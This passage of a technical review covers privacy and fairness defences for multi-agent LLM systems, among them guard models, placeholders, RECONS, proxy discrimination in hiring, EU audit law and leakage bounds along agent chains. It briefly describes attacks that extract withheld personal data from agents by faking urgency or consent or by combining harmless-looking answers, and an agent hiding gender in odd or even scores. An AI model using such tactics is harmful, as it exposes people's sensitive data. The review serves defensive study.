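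Cui and colleagues tested Maris on three systems, including one in which agents pick out hospital patients and write text messages to them. Attackers obtained forbidden data in 81% to 100% of queries without Maris and in none with it. Adding Maris to the hospital system required changing 14 of its 198 lines of code and writing the rules.

A guard model can also judge outgoing messages without such a list. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated conversations. For example, Emily gives her assistant David a meeting time and her ID number. Mike, who works for Emily, asks David's agent for both but is entitled only to the meeting time. With no defence, the agents protected 35.5% of the items they should have withheld. A guard model that could block messages raised this only to 47%, about the same as instructing the agent to protect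 privacy.

The guards' written reasoning suggested why. They saw that no one had blocked Emily's message to David, and concluded that he could share what it said. Under contextual integrity this is a mistake, because a fact that is appropriate for David to know may not be appropriate for Mike. The release checker in FlowSeal does not receive the agent's conversation, so this cue could not mislead it.

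Wen and colleagues got better results from an "instructor" model, which advises the agent on what it may share before the agent writes its reply. Agents with an instructor protected 75.9% of the items and also shared more of what they should. When attackers used better strategies, such as faking urgency or consent, the agents protected only 38.1%. Training an instructor on its failures raised protection against these attacks to 79.5%. In a separate test on new scenarios, the trained instructor protected 94.2% of the items.

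### Placeholders

*BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) describes another approach, which replaces sensitive text with placeholders such as "PERSON_1" before any agent reads it. The system stores the real values in a protected table and restores them only at an authorised step, such as when an email tool needs an address. The placeholders resemble the hidden variables in FIDES, but this system has to find the sensitive text in ordinary prose instead of relying on labelled fields.

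Ma and colleagues ran the same 200 tasks with early restoration, in which the system puts the values back while the agent is still planning, and late restoration, in which it waits for the authorised step. In the text the system passed on, 51% of the values were readable with early restoration and 1.6% with late. This difference follows almost automatically from the design, so the agent's own writing is a better test. Before the authorised step, the agent's writing contained 2.7% of the identifiers with late restoration, 4.8% with early restoration and 13.7% with no protection. The agents were about equally helpful, scoring 2.26 out of 3 with late restoration and 2.15 with early.

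Placeholders hide a person's identity better than they hide what happened to that person. Ma and colleagues observe that an agent that reads "PERSON_1" can still report what that person did.

### RECONS: detect, decide, transform

Ogundoyin and Ikram's RECONS, published in October 2026, combines several of these ideas and makes the receiver part of the check. Suppose the intake agent writes, "A mother of two who has managed four projects." RECONS would handle the message in three steps:

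1. **Detect.** Software searches the message for protected facts. Fixed patterns find items such as phone and account numbers, and a small model trained to recognise names and similar items finds more. A larger language model looks for facts expressed in other words, and should recognise that "a mother of two" states the applicant's gender.
2. **Decide.** The software checks whether this receiver may have this fact. If the message is going to the monitoring service, it passes unchanged. If it is going to the screening agent, it moves to the third step.
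3. **Transform.** The software encrypts an account number into another number of the same format, which someone with the key can reverse, and replaces a name with a consistent pseudonym. A language model rewrites descriptive phrases, perhaps producing "An applicant who has managed four projects." The detector checks the new version, and after three failed attempts the software deletes the phrase.

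Rewriting a phrase to remove a disclosure is difficult. In one case, the model changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", which the detector still counted as a disclosure. In a development test of 35 phrases, eight ended up being deleted.

The main test covered 405 scenarios not used in development. Without RECONS, 96.7% of the facts that should have been withheld remained readable to someone unauthorised. The table compares RECONS with Presidio, a widely available tool that removes fixed types of personal data, and with blanket redaction, which deletes every protected fact it detects. The last row shows RECONS with a fixed list of permitted facts that is the same for every receiver.

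| Method | Forbidden facts still disclosed | Authorised disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with a fixed list | 29.81% | 100% |

RECONS withheld about as much as blanket redaction and destroyed far less. However, the test included 34,581 forbidden disclosures but only 303 authorised ones, which came from 10 of the 405 scenarios. The fixed list also did about as well as the full system. The results therefore support having some policy about what may pass, but they provide little evidence about whether the policy needs to consider the receiver.

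A development test isolated that question better. Of 2,092 facts that the software had detected and should have withheld, the fixed list let 50 through to agents not entitled to them, while the receiver-aware version stopped all 50. A workplace where agents for payroll, leave and recruitment all handle the same records would probably produce more such cases than these scenarios did.

The detector, rather than the policy, was responsible for 95.5% of the remaining disclosures. It had missed the fact, so the later steps could not act on it. It did worst on facts that have to be recognized by their meaning, such as diagnoses and internal assessments, 55.7% of which still got through, compared with 17.6% of names and addresses.

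### Why proxies get through

All these checks look mainly for statements or paraphrases of the protected fact. A proxy such as the fourteen-month career break is neither, so even a perfect detector of disclosures should let it pass.

In the hospital test of Maris, one rule masked the patient's gender before the agent called a tool that writes text messages. The tool still received the patient's name and the reason for the message because it needed them. A first name such as Darrell usually reveals gender, and an invitation to a particular screening test may too. Cui and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the attacker obtained data matching the patient's record, so correctly inferring the gender from the name would not have counted.

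Ogundoyin and Ikram tested separately for inference and found none. They examined nearly 3,000 cases in which one route did not disclose the protected fact, and about 176,000 pairs of routes or agents that might have revealed it jointly. A model flagged a few hundred successes, but the researchers rejected all of them on inspection. This is reassuring about secrets such as account numbers, which are hard to guess from the rest of a message, but much less so about gender. The test looked for recovery of a specific value, and a summary can reveal a great deal about someone's gender without stating or proving it, for example by moving the odds from even to 9 to 1.

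*InferPriv* (2026) tests for this kind of leak by having a second model read only an assistant's reply and guess a sensitive fact about the user. Across 950 test cases, such inference revealed substantially more than direct statements did. The 2025 version of *1-2-3 Check* acknowledges that its method does not handle inference robustly.

Organisations may be legally required to address this problem. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner could count as processing data about sexual orientation, because readers could infer the person's orientation from the name. Gender is not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, but health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation are, and an agent's summary can hint at any of these three.

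### Asking what a reader could infer

Supporters of these systems could reply that, if the checker is a language model, the developer can change its question from "Does this message state the applicant's gender?" to "Could a reader work out the applicant's gender from it?" The rest of RECONS could stay the same.

Ma and colleagues tested how well a model answers that kind of question. They gave a judge model text that had passed through a privacy filter and a sensitive fact, and asked whether a reader would learn or confidently infer the fact. A person answered the same question for 102 items without seeing the judge's answers. The judge's answer was yes for 81% of the items, and the person's was yes for 58%. Their agreement was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.09 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A second person agreed with the first much more closely, with a kappa of 0.74.

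Larger judges did better. The best of three others, a model with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.49. The newest commercial models might do better still, but Ma and colleagues did not test any. The first judge erred mostly by reporting inferences that the person did not. A guard that made the same mistake would block many harmless messages.

People could infer every fact from the unfiltered text, but only 24% to 53% of the facts after filtering, depending on the method. These figures are rough because there were 17 items per method, but they suggest that removing direct statements also removes some of the information people use to infer the facts.

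The remaining text can still help a receiver infer what was removed, though. In another test, Ma and colleagues blanked out a value that their strongest detector had removed and asked a model to choose the original from four candidates of the same kind. The model was right 64% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Much smaller models did almost as well, so an employer could not assume that only a sophisticated receiver would make such inferences.

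A judge that sees one message at a time also can't tell what several harmless messages reveal together. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested defences against an attacker who asks different agents for harmless-looking pieces of information and combines the answers. According to Ogundoyin and Ikram's summary, prompting the agents to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of these attempts. Having each agent consider what the attacker might be trying to learn reduced leaks substantially. Letting the agents discuss risky requests gave the best balance between blocking them and answering harmless ones, although it meant more communication between the agents that the rule was supposed to keep apart.

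In hiring, better reasoning alone would not show how much a career break reveals about an applicant's gender. That depends on how many men and women among the applicants have taken one, which the summary does not include. The employer could estimate how much the summaries reveal on average by having a model guess the applicant's gender from each of several hundred summaries and comparing the guesses with the forms. Unlike a judge's opinion, these guesses have known right answers. They would not show which summaries to block, though, because a model that learned nothing from a summary would still guess correctly about half the time.

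## The case that hiding an attribute does not stop its use

The employer could learn how much the summaries reveal by having a model guess gender from them, but not whether the scores depend on gender. Fairness researchers care mainly about the scores. They use the term unawareness, or blindness, for trying to make a decision fair by withholding an attribute from the decision-maker. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defines unawareness as requiring only that an algorithm not explicitly use protected attributes. A need-to-know rule that keeps gender from the screening agent applies the same policy to one agent in a chain. Fairness researchers object that other details in the application can stand in for gender.

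### Redundant encoding

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) made an early form of the objection in *Discrimination-aware data mining*. They studied rules that software extracts from records of past decisions, such as "people in this neighbourhood rarely get credit". Deleting race from the records does not make the rules safe, because background knowledge such as a census can connect a neighbourhood to a race.

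Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini give an example of redlining, with invented figures, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*. A lender gives a bad credit rating to 25% of people in New York, but to 95% of those in one neighbourhood. Its records don't include race, but the census shows that 80% of the neighbourhood is black. Only five of every 100 residents avoid a bad rating. Even if all five are black, 75 of the 80 black residents get one. That is at least 94% of black residents, more than three and a half times the rate for the whole city.

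Redlining relies on one strong proxy. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a more general problem, redundant encoding, in which many other features also encode the attribute, so deleting it does not remove the information. The paper cites a study of Facebook users that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends. Deleting his own "interested in" entry would almost certainly not have hidden his orientation. According to the paper, such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) dismisses ignoring protected attributes as ineffective for the same reason.

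These researchers had large personal records in mind, such as months or years of online activity. The objection is weaker for a one-paragraph summary of a job application, which contains far less information. How much weaker depends on how many clues the summary keeps.

### How a model rebuilds a penalty

Biased past decisions can make a model act on what its inputs reveal about gender.

Suppose an employer has scored applicants out of 100 for years. Equal numbers of men and women applied, and they were equally able, but the recruiters marked women down by 4 points, so men averaged 70 and women 66. The employer now fits a model to those scores. The employer hides gender, S (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), from the model but includes Z, which is 1 if the applicant's first name is more common among women and 0 otherwise. Z equals S for 90% of the women and 90% of the men, and it has no bearing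 on the work.

1. Of the applicants with Z = 1, 90% are women, so their average past score is 0.9 × 66 + 0.1 × 70 = 66.4.
2. Of those with Z = 0, 10% are women, so their average is 0.1 × 66 + 0.9 × 70 = 69.6.
3. The model learns the difference between these averages and puts a weight of 66.4 − 69.6 = −3.2 on Z.
4. The employer uses the model on new applicants. Women average 0.9 × 66.4 + 0.1 × 69.6 = 66.72, and men average 0.1 × 66.4 + 0.9 × 69.6 = 69.28.

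The gap is 2.56 points, or 64% of the original 4. The penalty shrinks by a fifth when the model learns it from an imperfect proxy, and by another fifth when the model applies it to people whose names do not all match their gender (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Individuals can fare very differently from their group. A man with a name more common among women loses 3.2 points compared with other men, and a woman with a name more common among men avoids that loss.

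More proxies bring the gap closer to 4, because together they identify gender more reliably. The model in effect estimates S from the proxies and applies the 4-point penalty to its estimate. The share of the penalty that survives equals the share of the variation in S that the proxies explain. If k proxies each match S with probability a, and are independent of one another within each gender, that share is

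kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r = (2a − 1)².

| Number of proxies | Gap if each matches 90% of the time | Gap if each matches 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.37 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 3.79 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 3.96 | 2.70 |

A single clue that matches the hidden attribute 60% of the time is little better than a coin toss and carries over only 4% of the penalty, but 50 such clues together carry over two-thirds. Clues that repeat one another would add much less.

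The employer could have closed the gap completely by including gender when fitting the model and then scoring every new applicant as if S were 0. The model would have put the −4 penalty on gender and nothing on the name. Hiding gender during fitting mixed the penalty into the weight on the name, where it is harder to find.

The example depends on biased past scores. If the recruiters had been fair, the model would have learned no penalty and given the name no weight. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much such bias matters in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using seven datasets that included loan, crime and medical data. In the training data, they changed good outcomes to bad ones for some of the disadvantaged group, removed some of the group's records, and made proxies stronger or weaker. They then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing records led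 to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while combining proxies with biased outcomes could be far more harmful.

A screening agent is a language model, and nobody has fitted it to one employer's scores in this way. It may have learned similar patterns from its training text or from past decisions in its instructions, but only an audit of the agent can show whether it acts on them.

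### Defining proxy use

The definition of proxy use by Datta and colleagues has a numerical version. It gives every intermediate result in a program two scores between 0 and 1, one for its association with the protected attribute and one for its influence on the output. The association between a result X and the attribute S is

1 − [H(X|S) + H(S|X)] / H(X,S),

where H(X|S) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once S is known, and H(X,S) is the uncertainty about both together. For the first name in the example, each of the two terms in the square brackets is 0.469 and the total is 1.469, so the association is 0.36. Influence is the probability that the output changes when the result is swapped for that of a randomly chosen person. Half of such swaps would change the name indicator and therefore the score, so the influence is 0.5. In one of their experiments, Datta and colleagues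 set both thresholds at 0.1, and the name would easily exceed them.

The association measure covers both how well the result predicts gender and how well gender predicts the result. A whole application usually predicts gender well, so measuring only the first would flag almost any model that reads applications. Measuring both picks out only the part of the calculation that corresponds to gender.

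Datta and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer deletes a proxy. They trained a model to predict income from US census data without marital status, which they treated as protected. The model used "relationship status", which was nearly the same thing. After they removed that feature and retrained the model, its predictions had little association with marital status, but one part of the model had formed a new proxy by combining age, sex and capital losses. Their repair program replaced that part of the calculation with a constant rather than removing all three features, which left most of the model intact.

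The method has two limits that matter for agents. It needs access to the program's internal steps, and Datta and colleagues say a deep learning model written in their language would be too large to analyse. Their software also misses cases in which many proxies each have a weak influence but together have a strong one, as in the right-hand column of the table.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination by asking what would happen if someone set the proxy by hand. They separate gender itself, which nobody can change in an experiment, from proxies such as a name, which a tester can change. With R for the score and P for the proxy, a model avoids proxy discrimination if

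P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′,

where "do" means that the tester sets the proxy and then lets everything it affects change too. The model in the example fails, because changing the name changes the score by 3.2 points.

Removing the name would fix that model. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that withholding a proxy is enough if the proxy does not affect any other feature the model reads. Suppose, however, that past managers gave an employee with a woman's name performance ratings 2 points lower than they would have given the same person with a man's name. If the model adds the rating to its score, those 2 points survive after the employer deletes the name. A model that could see the name could add them back:

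effect of a woman's name = (weight on name) + (weight on rating) × (−2) = 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0.

In this case, a need-to-know rule that withheld the name would prevent the correction. But the correction requires a reliable estimate of the 2-point effect, which the employer would rarely have.

### Testing features for proxy capacity

Most companies cannot draw a complete causal diagram of their data. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a simpler test for lenders, who must avoid using race or sex in credit decisions. Sharma measures a feature's *proxy capacity*, which is how strongly its most revealing value points to a group. The test flags the feature if, among people with some value or range of values, the group's share reaches

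T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of everyone, and B is the lender's chosen limit on the strength of evidence, expressed as a likelihood ratio like those given earlier for the career break and other cues. Fixing B instead of the share means the test requires equally strong evidence to flag a feature, whether the group is large or small.

Checking a feature's most revealing value catches proxies that averages miss. For example, membership of a women's engineering society reveals a lot about the few applicants who mention it but nothing about the rest. Sharma simulated a similar feature that only 1% of people had. At the strongest setting, 92% of those people belonged to a group that made up 20% of the population, but the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.19.

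Sharma also offers an alternative to deleting a flagged feature. A second model learns to adjust each person's value for that feature, using their other features, so that no value is too strongly associated with the group. It needs group labels only during training. In Californian census data, the test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race", which made up about 12% of people overall but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. One version of the adjustment lowered the group's highest share at any education value to 16% and kept 77% of the accuracy that education had added to an income prediction. Random noise that lowered the share by about as much removed all of that added accuracy.

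The test checks only one feature at a time. With equal numbers of men and women and B = 5, it flags a feature if at least 83% of the people who have it are women. The career break (75%), the school volunteering (67%) and the languages degree (60%) would all pass, although together they make the reader 90% sure that the applicant is a woman. Sharma acknowledges this limit and expects lenders to monitor group outcomes as well. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which sponsored the work and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

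Sharma suggests extending the idea to language models. A classifier would estimate group membership from the whole text a model is about to read, and another step would rewrite any text that revealed too much. This would catch combinations of cues in the intake agent's summary. Sharma has not tested it, and rewriting could remove facts the screening agent needs.

### Letting an auditor hold the attribute

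Fairness researchers therefore want someone to have the attribute and use it to test decisions. Dwork and colleagues point out that an auditor can assess a classifier's fairness using data the classifier does not have. In the hiring example, the monitoring service could keep each applicant's gender, collect the scores and compare them by gender, without sharing the gender field or the comparison with the screening agent. A need-to-know rule can allow this because only the auditor needs to know gender.

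An auditor could make several checks. For the model that reads first names but not gender, they would give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Look for gender among the inputs | Not there |
| Change the gender field and keep the name | No change in score |
| Change the name and keep the gender field | Score changes by 3.2 points |
| Change gender and let the name change with it | Average change of 2.56 points |
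| Compare equally able men and women | Gap of 2.56 points |

The second check is the flip test. It has the same form as noninterference, f(s, x) = f(s′, x), except that f is the final decision instead of what the receiver sees. Datta and colleagues note that their basic notion of influence is the same as what security researchers call interference. If the summary satisfies noninterference, so does the score, because the gender field can reach the screening agent only through the summary. But the score can satisfy it even when the summary does not, since a screening agent might read "she" and ignore it.

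The flip test is useful when the auditor runs it on the whole chain of agents, because it then detects any causal leak that changes a score. If the auditor runs it on the screening agent alone, a model that never receives gender will always pass, even with the 2.56-point gap, because there is no gender input to flip.

*Counterfactual fairness* is a stricter standard. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, write it as

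P(Ŷ(S←s) | X, S) = P(Ŷ(S←s′) | X, S),

where Ŷ(S←s) is the decision that this person would have received if their attribute had been s. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a loan application in which race or gender changes and everything else stays the same, but that is the flip test again. The definition relies on a causal model, in which anything that gender affects would change too. A woman's counterpart would probably have had a different name and might not have taken a career break.

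But nobody observes what name a person would have had if they had been born the other sex. If everyone would have had the other kind of name, changing gender would move every score by 3.2 points, up for some people and down for others. If instead 80% of people would have had the other kind of name and 20% would have had the same name, a fifth of the scores would not move at all. Both assumptions fit the data and give the same average change of 2.56 points, so we cannot tell from the data which individuals the model treated unfairly. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid evaluating individual effects for this reason.

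Comparing groups needs no causal model, but the auditor must choose what to compare. *Demographic parity* requires equal acceptance rates for men and women. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could meet it by accepting qualified men and unqualified women in equal proportions. They prefer *equal opportunity*, which requires equal acceptance rates for the men and women who would have succeeded. An employer can rarely check this fully, because it does not find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

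Hardt and colleagues tried these standards on about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003. They simulated a lender that used the same cutoff for every race. Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would have repaid. The single cutoff earned 99.3% of the profit possible with a separate cutoff for each race, and the equal opportunity standard earned 92.8%. Hiding race from the lender therefore did not give people who would have repaid an equal chance of qualifying. This is not evidence that the scores used race, because they may have predicted repayment less accurately for some groups.

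Group statistics cannot show whether a score relies on a stand-in for a hidden attribute. Hardt and colleagues describe two hypothetical lenders whose scores have exactly the same statistical relationship with race and repayment. One combines financial records with a stand-in for race, such as the language people speak at home. The other uses only wealth, which affects repayment directly and also differs by race. Any test based only on race, repayment and scores gives the same result for both lenders, although most people would object much more to the first.

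A gap can also have an acceptable explanation. The University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men overall because women applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a *resolving variable*, meaning that gender may affect the outcome through it without the auditor counting that effect as discrimination. An auditor of the hiring system would have to decide whether recent experience is such a variable. Marking down career breaks may be acceptable if it is, but is otherwise discrimination.

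### EU rules on sensitive data for audits

Audits need data that European law restricts. The GDPR forbids organisations to process what it calls special categories of data unless an exception applies. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias checks by providers of high-risk AI systems. The EU widened that exception in 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

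The new rule is Article 4a of the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, explains that providers of high-risk systems may use special categories of data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must also meet conditions that include the following:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the purpose.
- Technical limits restrict any re-use of the data.
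- The provider uses state-of-the-art security.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

The article extends this possibility to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that uses a screening agent built by someone else is a deployer.

Lawmakers disagreed about how strict the test should be. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities advised keeping such processing strictly necessary and narrowly defined, the National Law Review reported. The EU institutions' compromise restored the "strict necessity" standard, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

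Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data for audits but does not require audits. The Act classifies AI that screens job applicants as high-risk, which brings separate duties to check training data for bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for many systems to 2027 and 2028.

Gender is not a special category, so the employer in the example could audit for it under the GDPR's ordinary rules. To audit for ethnic origin or disability, the employer would normally have to meet the conditions of Article 4a or find another exception. The duty to delete the data after correcting a bias may also be awkward for an employer whose agents change with every model update, because each new version could need another audit.

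### Reasons to hide the attribute anyway

Unawareness still helps. In the regression example, it cut the gap from 4 points to 2.56, and it would have cut the gap to 0.16 if there had been only a single weak proxy. It also completely blocks explicit use. If a screening agent would mark an applicant down on reading the word "female", keeping the word out of the summary prevents that. The fairness researchers' argument shows that hiding gender is not enough, but it does not show that an employer should reveal gender to the screening agent.

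It is also easy to check that an attribute is hidden when the inputs are a fixed list of fields. An inspector can read the list without collecting anyone's gender, drawing a causal diagram or deciding which gaps between groups are acceptable. Checking free text is much harder, because the inspector has to look for every paraphrase of the attribute.

The law may also require unawareness. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision-maker uses a protected attribute, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking process produces unequal outcomes. Sharma writes that developers usually try to avoid disparate treatment by building models without protected attributes. According to Wang and colleagues, the US consumer finance regulator expects lenders to be fair without collecting or using an applicant's race, religion or sex.

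Such rules conflict with some remedies that fairness researchers propose. The correction by Hardt and colleagues can set a different cutoff for each group, so the decision-maker must know each applicant's group. Adding back 2 points for a woman's name raises the same problem. Auditing past decisions avoids this problem, as does Sharma's adjustment once training is over. However, Sharma warns that the law has not clearly settled whether developers may use group data even during training.

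### Risks of keeping the attribute for audits

The auditor may not have the attribute. Wang and colleagues note that people applying for jobs in fields dominated by the other gender may withhold their gender because they fear discrimination. Datta and colleagues accept that an auditor may then have to infer the protected attribute to find out whether a system is using it. They think the inference is justified because its purpose is different, but the people concerned might disagree.

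Inferred attributes also make proxies look weaker than they are. Sharma gives the example of an estimator that assigns a 90% probability of membership to everyone in a group and 10% to everyone outside it. If 95% of the people with some feature belong to the group, their estimates average 86%. An auditor with a 95% threshold would miss the proxy unless they lowered the threshold to allow for the error.

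Someone could steal stored gender, ethnicity and health data, or the employer could later use it for marketing or to single out employees. In a system of agents, the auditor might also reveal the attribute to other agents. If the monitoring service notices that women's scores look low and asks the screening agent to reconsider three named applicants, it has in effect told the screening agent that they are women. Reporting only group averages to the employer is safer, but if only one woman applied, the average for women would reveal her score.

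## The case for measuring and capping what messages reveal

An auditor who reports only group averages still reveals something about each applicant, though usually very little. Information theorists try to measure and limit what every message between agents reveals about a sensitive attribute, such as an applicant's gender. Noninterference is the special case in which the gender field itself contributes nothing to the message.

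A limit of zero on everything the summary reveals would rarely work. Suppose the screening agent needs to know whether an applicant has taken a career break of a year or more. In the invented figures used earlier, 12% of women and 4% of men had taken one. However carefully the intake agent words it, a summary that answers the question reveals at least as much about gender as the answer itself does, which is about 0.016 bits when equal numbers of men and women apply. To reveal less, the summary would sometimes have to leave the question unanswered or answer it wrongly.

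### Counting in bits and in guesses

One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If half the applicants are women, a reader who knows nothing else about an applicant is uncertain about her gender by exactly one bit, written H(S) = 1. After reading the summary, the reader has an average uncertainty of H(S|M). Mutual information is the difference:

I(M;S) = H(S) − H(S|M).

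Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) put it as "information leaked = initial uncertainty - remaining uncertainty".

Suppose every summary lets the reader guess gender correctly 90% of the time, equally often for men and women. Then

H(S|M) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47

I(M;S) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

An employer may find it easier to think in terms of guesses. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) defines a secret's *vulnerability* as the probability of guessing it correctly in one try. In the example, the summary raises the vulnerability of gender from 50% to 90%. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the new vulnerability to the old, log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. The table compares the two measures, again assuming equal numbers of men and women and equally revealing summaries.

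| Correct guesses | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The measures can disagree about which of two systems is worse. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret about one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing, while the second always reveals the last nine bits. The second is worse as measured by mutual information, but an attacker with one guess succeeds more than one time in eight against the first and only one time in 2⁵⁵ against the second.

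Even for a secret as short as gender, the best-guess measure, min-entropy leakage, can miss differences in how much the summaries reveal. Suppose half the applicants are women. A reader can guess gender correctly 90% of the time if every summary gives a hint that is 90% reliable, or if 80% of summaries state the gender and the rest reveal nothing. The mutual information is 0.53 bits in the first case and 0.8 bits in the second. The best-guess measure can also miss a leak completely. Suppose only one applicant in ten is a woman, and some summaries raise the probability that the applicant is a woman from 10% to 40%. The best guess is still "man" for every applicant, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) treats min-entropy leakage as a special case of g-leakage, in which the analyst decides how much each guess is worth to the attacker.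 An employer could use g-leakage to give more weight to correctly identifying a woman.

Both measures are averages, so they can be low even when a few people are seriously exposed. For the three cues in the earlier Bayes' rule example, a summary that reported whether each was present would reveal less than 0.03 bits on average, because most applicants have none. The one applicant in a thousand who has all three would still look 90% likely to be a woman. An employer who wanted to protect each applicant would instead cap the largest shift in the odds that any summary could cause. Sharma's limit for lenders does this, but only for one feature at a time.

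### Limiting what a message can carry

An employer can measure leakage only after collecting messages, and a sender might behave differently later. Limiting the message format caps leakage in advance. A message with only k possible values can carry at most log₂ k bits, so a whole-number score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, even if an attacker controls the intake agent.

This protects long secrets well. A random 16-digit account number contains about 53 bits, and one score can carry only one of its digits. But gender needs just one bit, so the intake agent could reveal it by giving women odd scores and men even scores, without changing any score by more than one point.

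Messages made of typed fields, like those in Maris, have the same weakness. They carry less information than free text but can still leak a one-bit secret. Five scores from 1 to 10 have 100,000 possible combinations, or 16.6 bits. Typed fields do leave no room for a phrase such as "warm and supportive", and they make leaks much easier to measure. An employer can count how often men and women receive each of the ten scores, but couldn't do the same for every paragraph an agent might write.

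If a sender wants to reveal an applicant's gender, the channel must carry less than one bit to keep it partly hidden, and even a yes-or-no answer can carry a full bit. If software outside the agent reversed a random 10% of the answers, the channel could carry at most 0.53 bits, but one applicant in ten would get the wrong answer. Each further message about the same applicant adds to what the sender can convey, and so can the choice of whether to send one.

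A cap on the format is therefore most useful when the secret is much longer than the message. The employer protects gender better by keeping that field away from the intake agent, and can then measure what the remaining proxies reveal.

### Leakage along a chain of agents

If one agent's summary reveals 0.1 bits about gender, later agents cannot extract more than 0.1 bits from it. This is the data-processing inequality. If an agent produces an output R from the message M alone, then

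I(R;S) ≤ I(M;S).

The later agent might restate a vague hint plainly as "probably a woman". That wording could do more harm than the hint, but it would be no more reliable.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, reach a more alarming result about chains of agents. In their model, agent i reads the previous agent's output Oᵢ₋₁, some public or task-related inputs Dᵢ, and a secret Sᵢ that only it holds. It then produces Oᵢ. The secrets are independent of one another. Each agent stays within a limit εᵢ on what its output reveals about its own secret, so I(Oᵢ;Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. Asif and Amiri prove that the final output of a chain of n agents reveals at most

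2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + 2εₙ₋₁ + εₙ

bits about all the secrets together. With four agents at 0.1 bits each, this is 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.5 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leakage grows as it moves along the chain and that early agents need the strictest limits.

The data-processing inequality gives a much lower ceiling. Assume that the public inputs carry no information about the secrets and that each agent's inputs are independent of everything the earlier agents read. Write Lₙ for the total leak, I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ). The argument takes four steps:

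1. The chain rule for mutual information separates the last agent's secret from the others: Lₙ = I(Oₙ;Sₙ) + I(Oₙ; S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ).
2. The last agent's own limit caps the first term at εₙ.
3. The last agent can learn about the earlier secrets only from Oₙ₋₁. By the data-processing inequality, the second term is at most I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁ | Sₙ).
4. The last secret is unrelated to the earlier secrets and outputs, so knowing it makes no difference. The second term is therefore at most I(Oₙ₋₁; S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁), which is Lₙ₋₁.

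Together these steps give Lₙ ≤ εₙ + Lₙ₋₁. Applying the same argument to each earlier agent in turn gives

Lₙ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

Four agents at 0.1 bits each can therefore leak at most 0.4 bits. They reach that limit if each forwards everything it received and adds a 0.1-bit hint about its own secret. With ten agents, the plain sum is 1 bit, while the doubling formula gives 102.3 bits.

The proof by Asif and Amiri reaches a higher number because it separates the secrets in the opposite order, starting with the first. It then has to ask what each output reveals about that agent's secret to someone who already knows all the earlier ones. This can exceed εᵢ. For example, if an agent reports only whether its own secret bit matches the previous agent's, the report alone reveals nothing about its bit, but a reader who knows the previous bit can work it out. Asif and Amiri cap the excess at everything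 the previous output revealed about the earlier secrets. The running total already includes that leakage, so their proof counts it twice at every stage:

total after agent i ≤ εᵢ + 2 × (total after agent i − 1).

With limits of 0.1 bits, the totals are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5. The ceiling is valid under the same assumptions, but the doubling comes from the order of the calculation. The plain sum counts every agent's limit equally, so the theorem is no reason to be stricter with early agents. There may be other reasons, such as how many agents read an early message.

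### When other inputs contain clues

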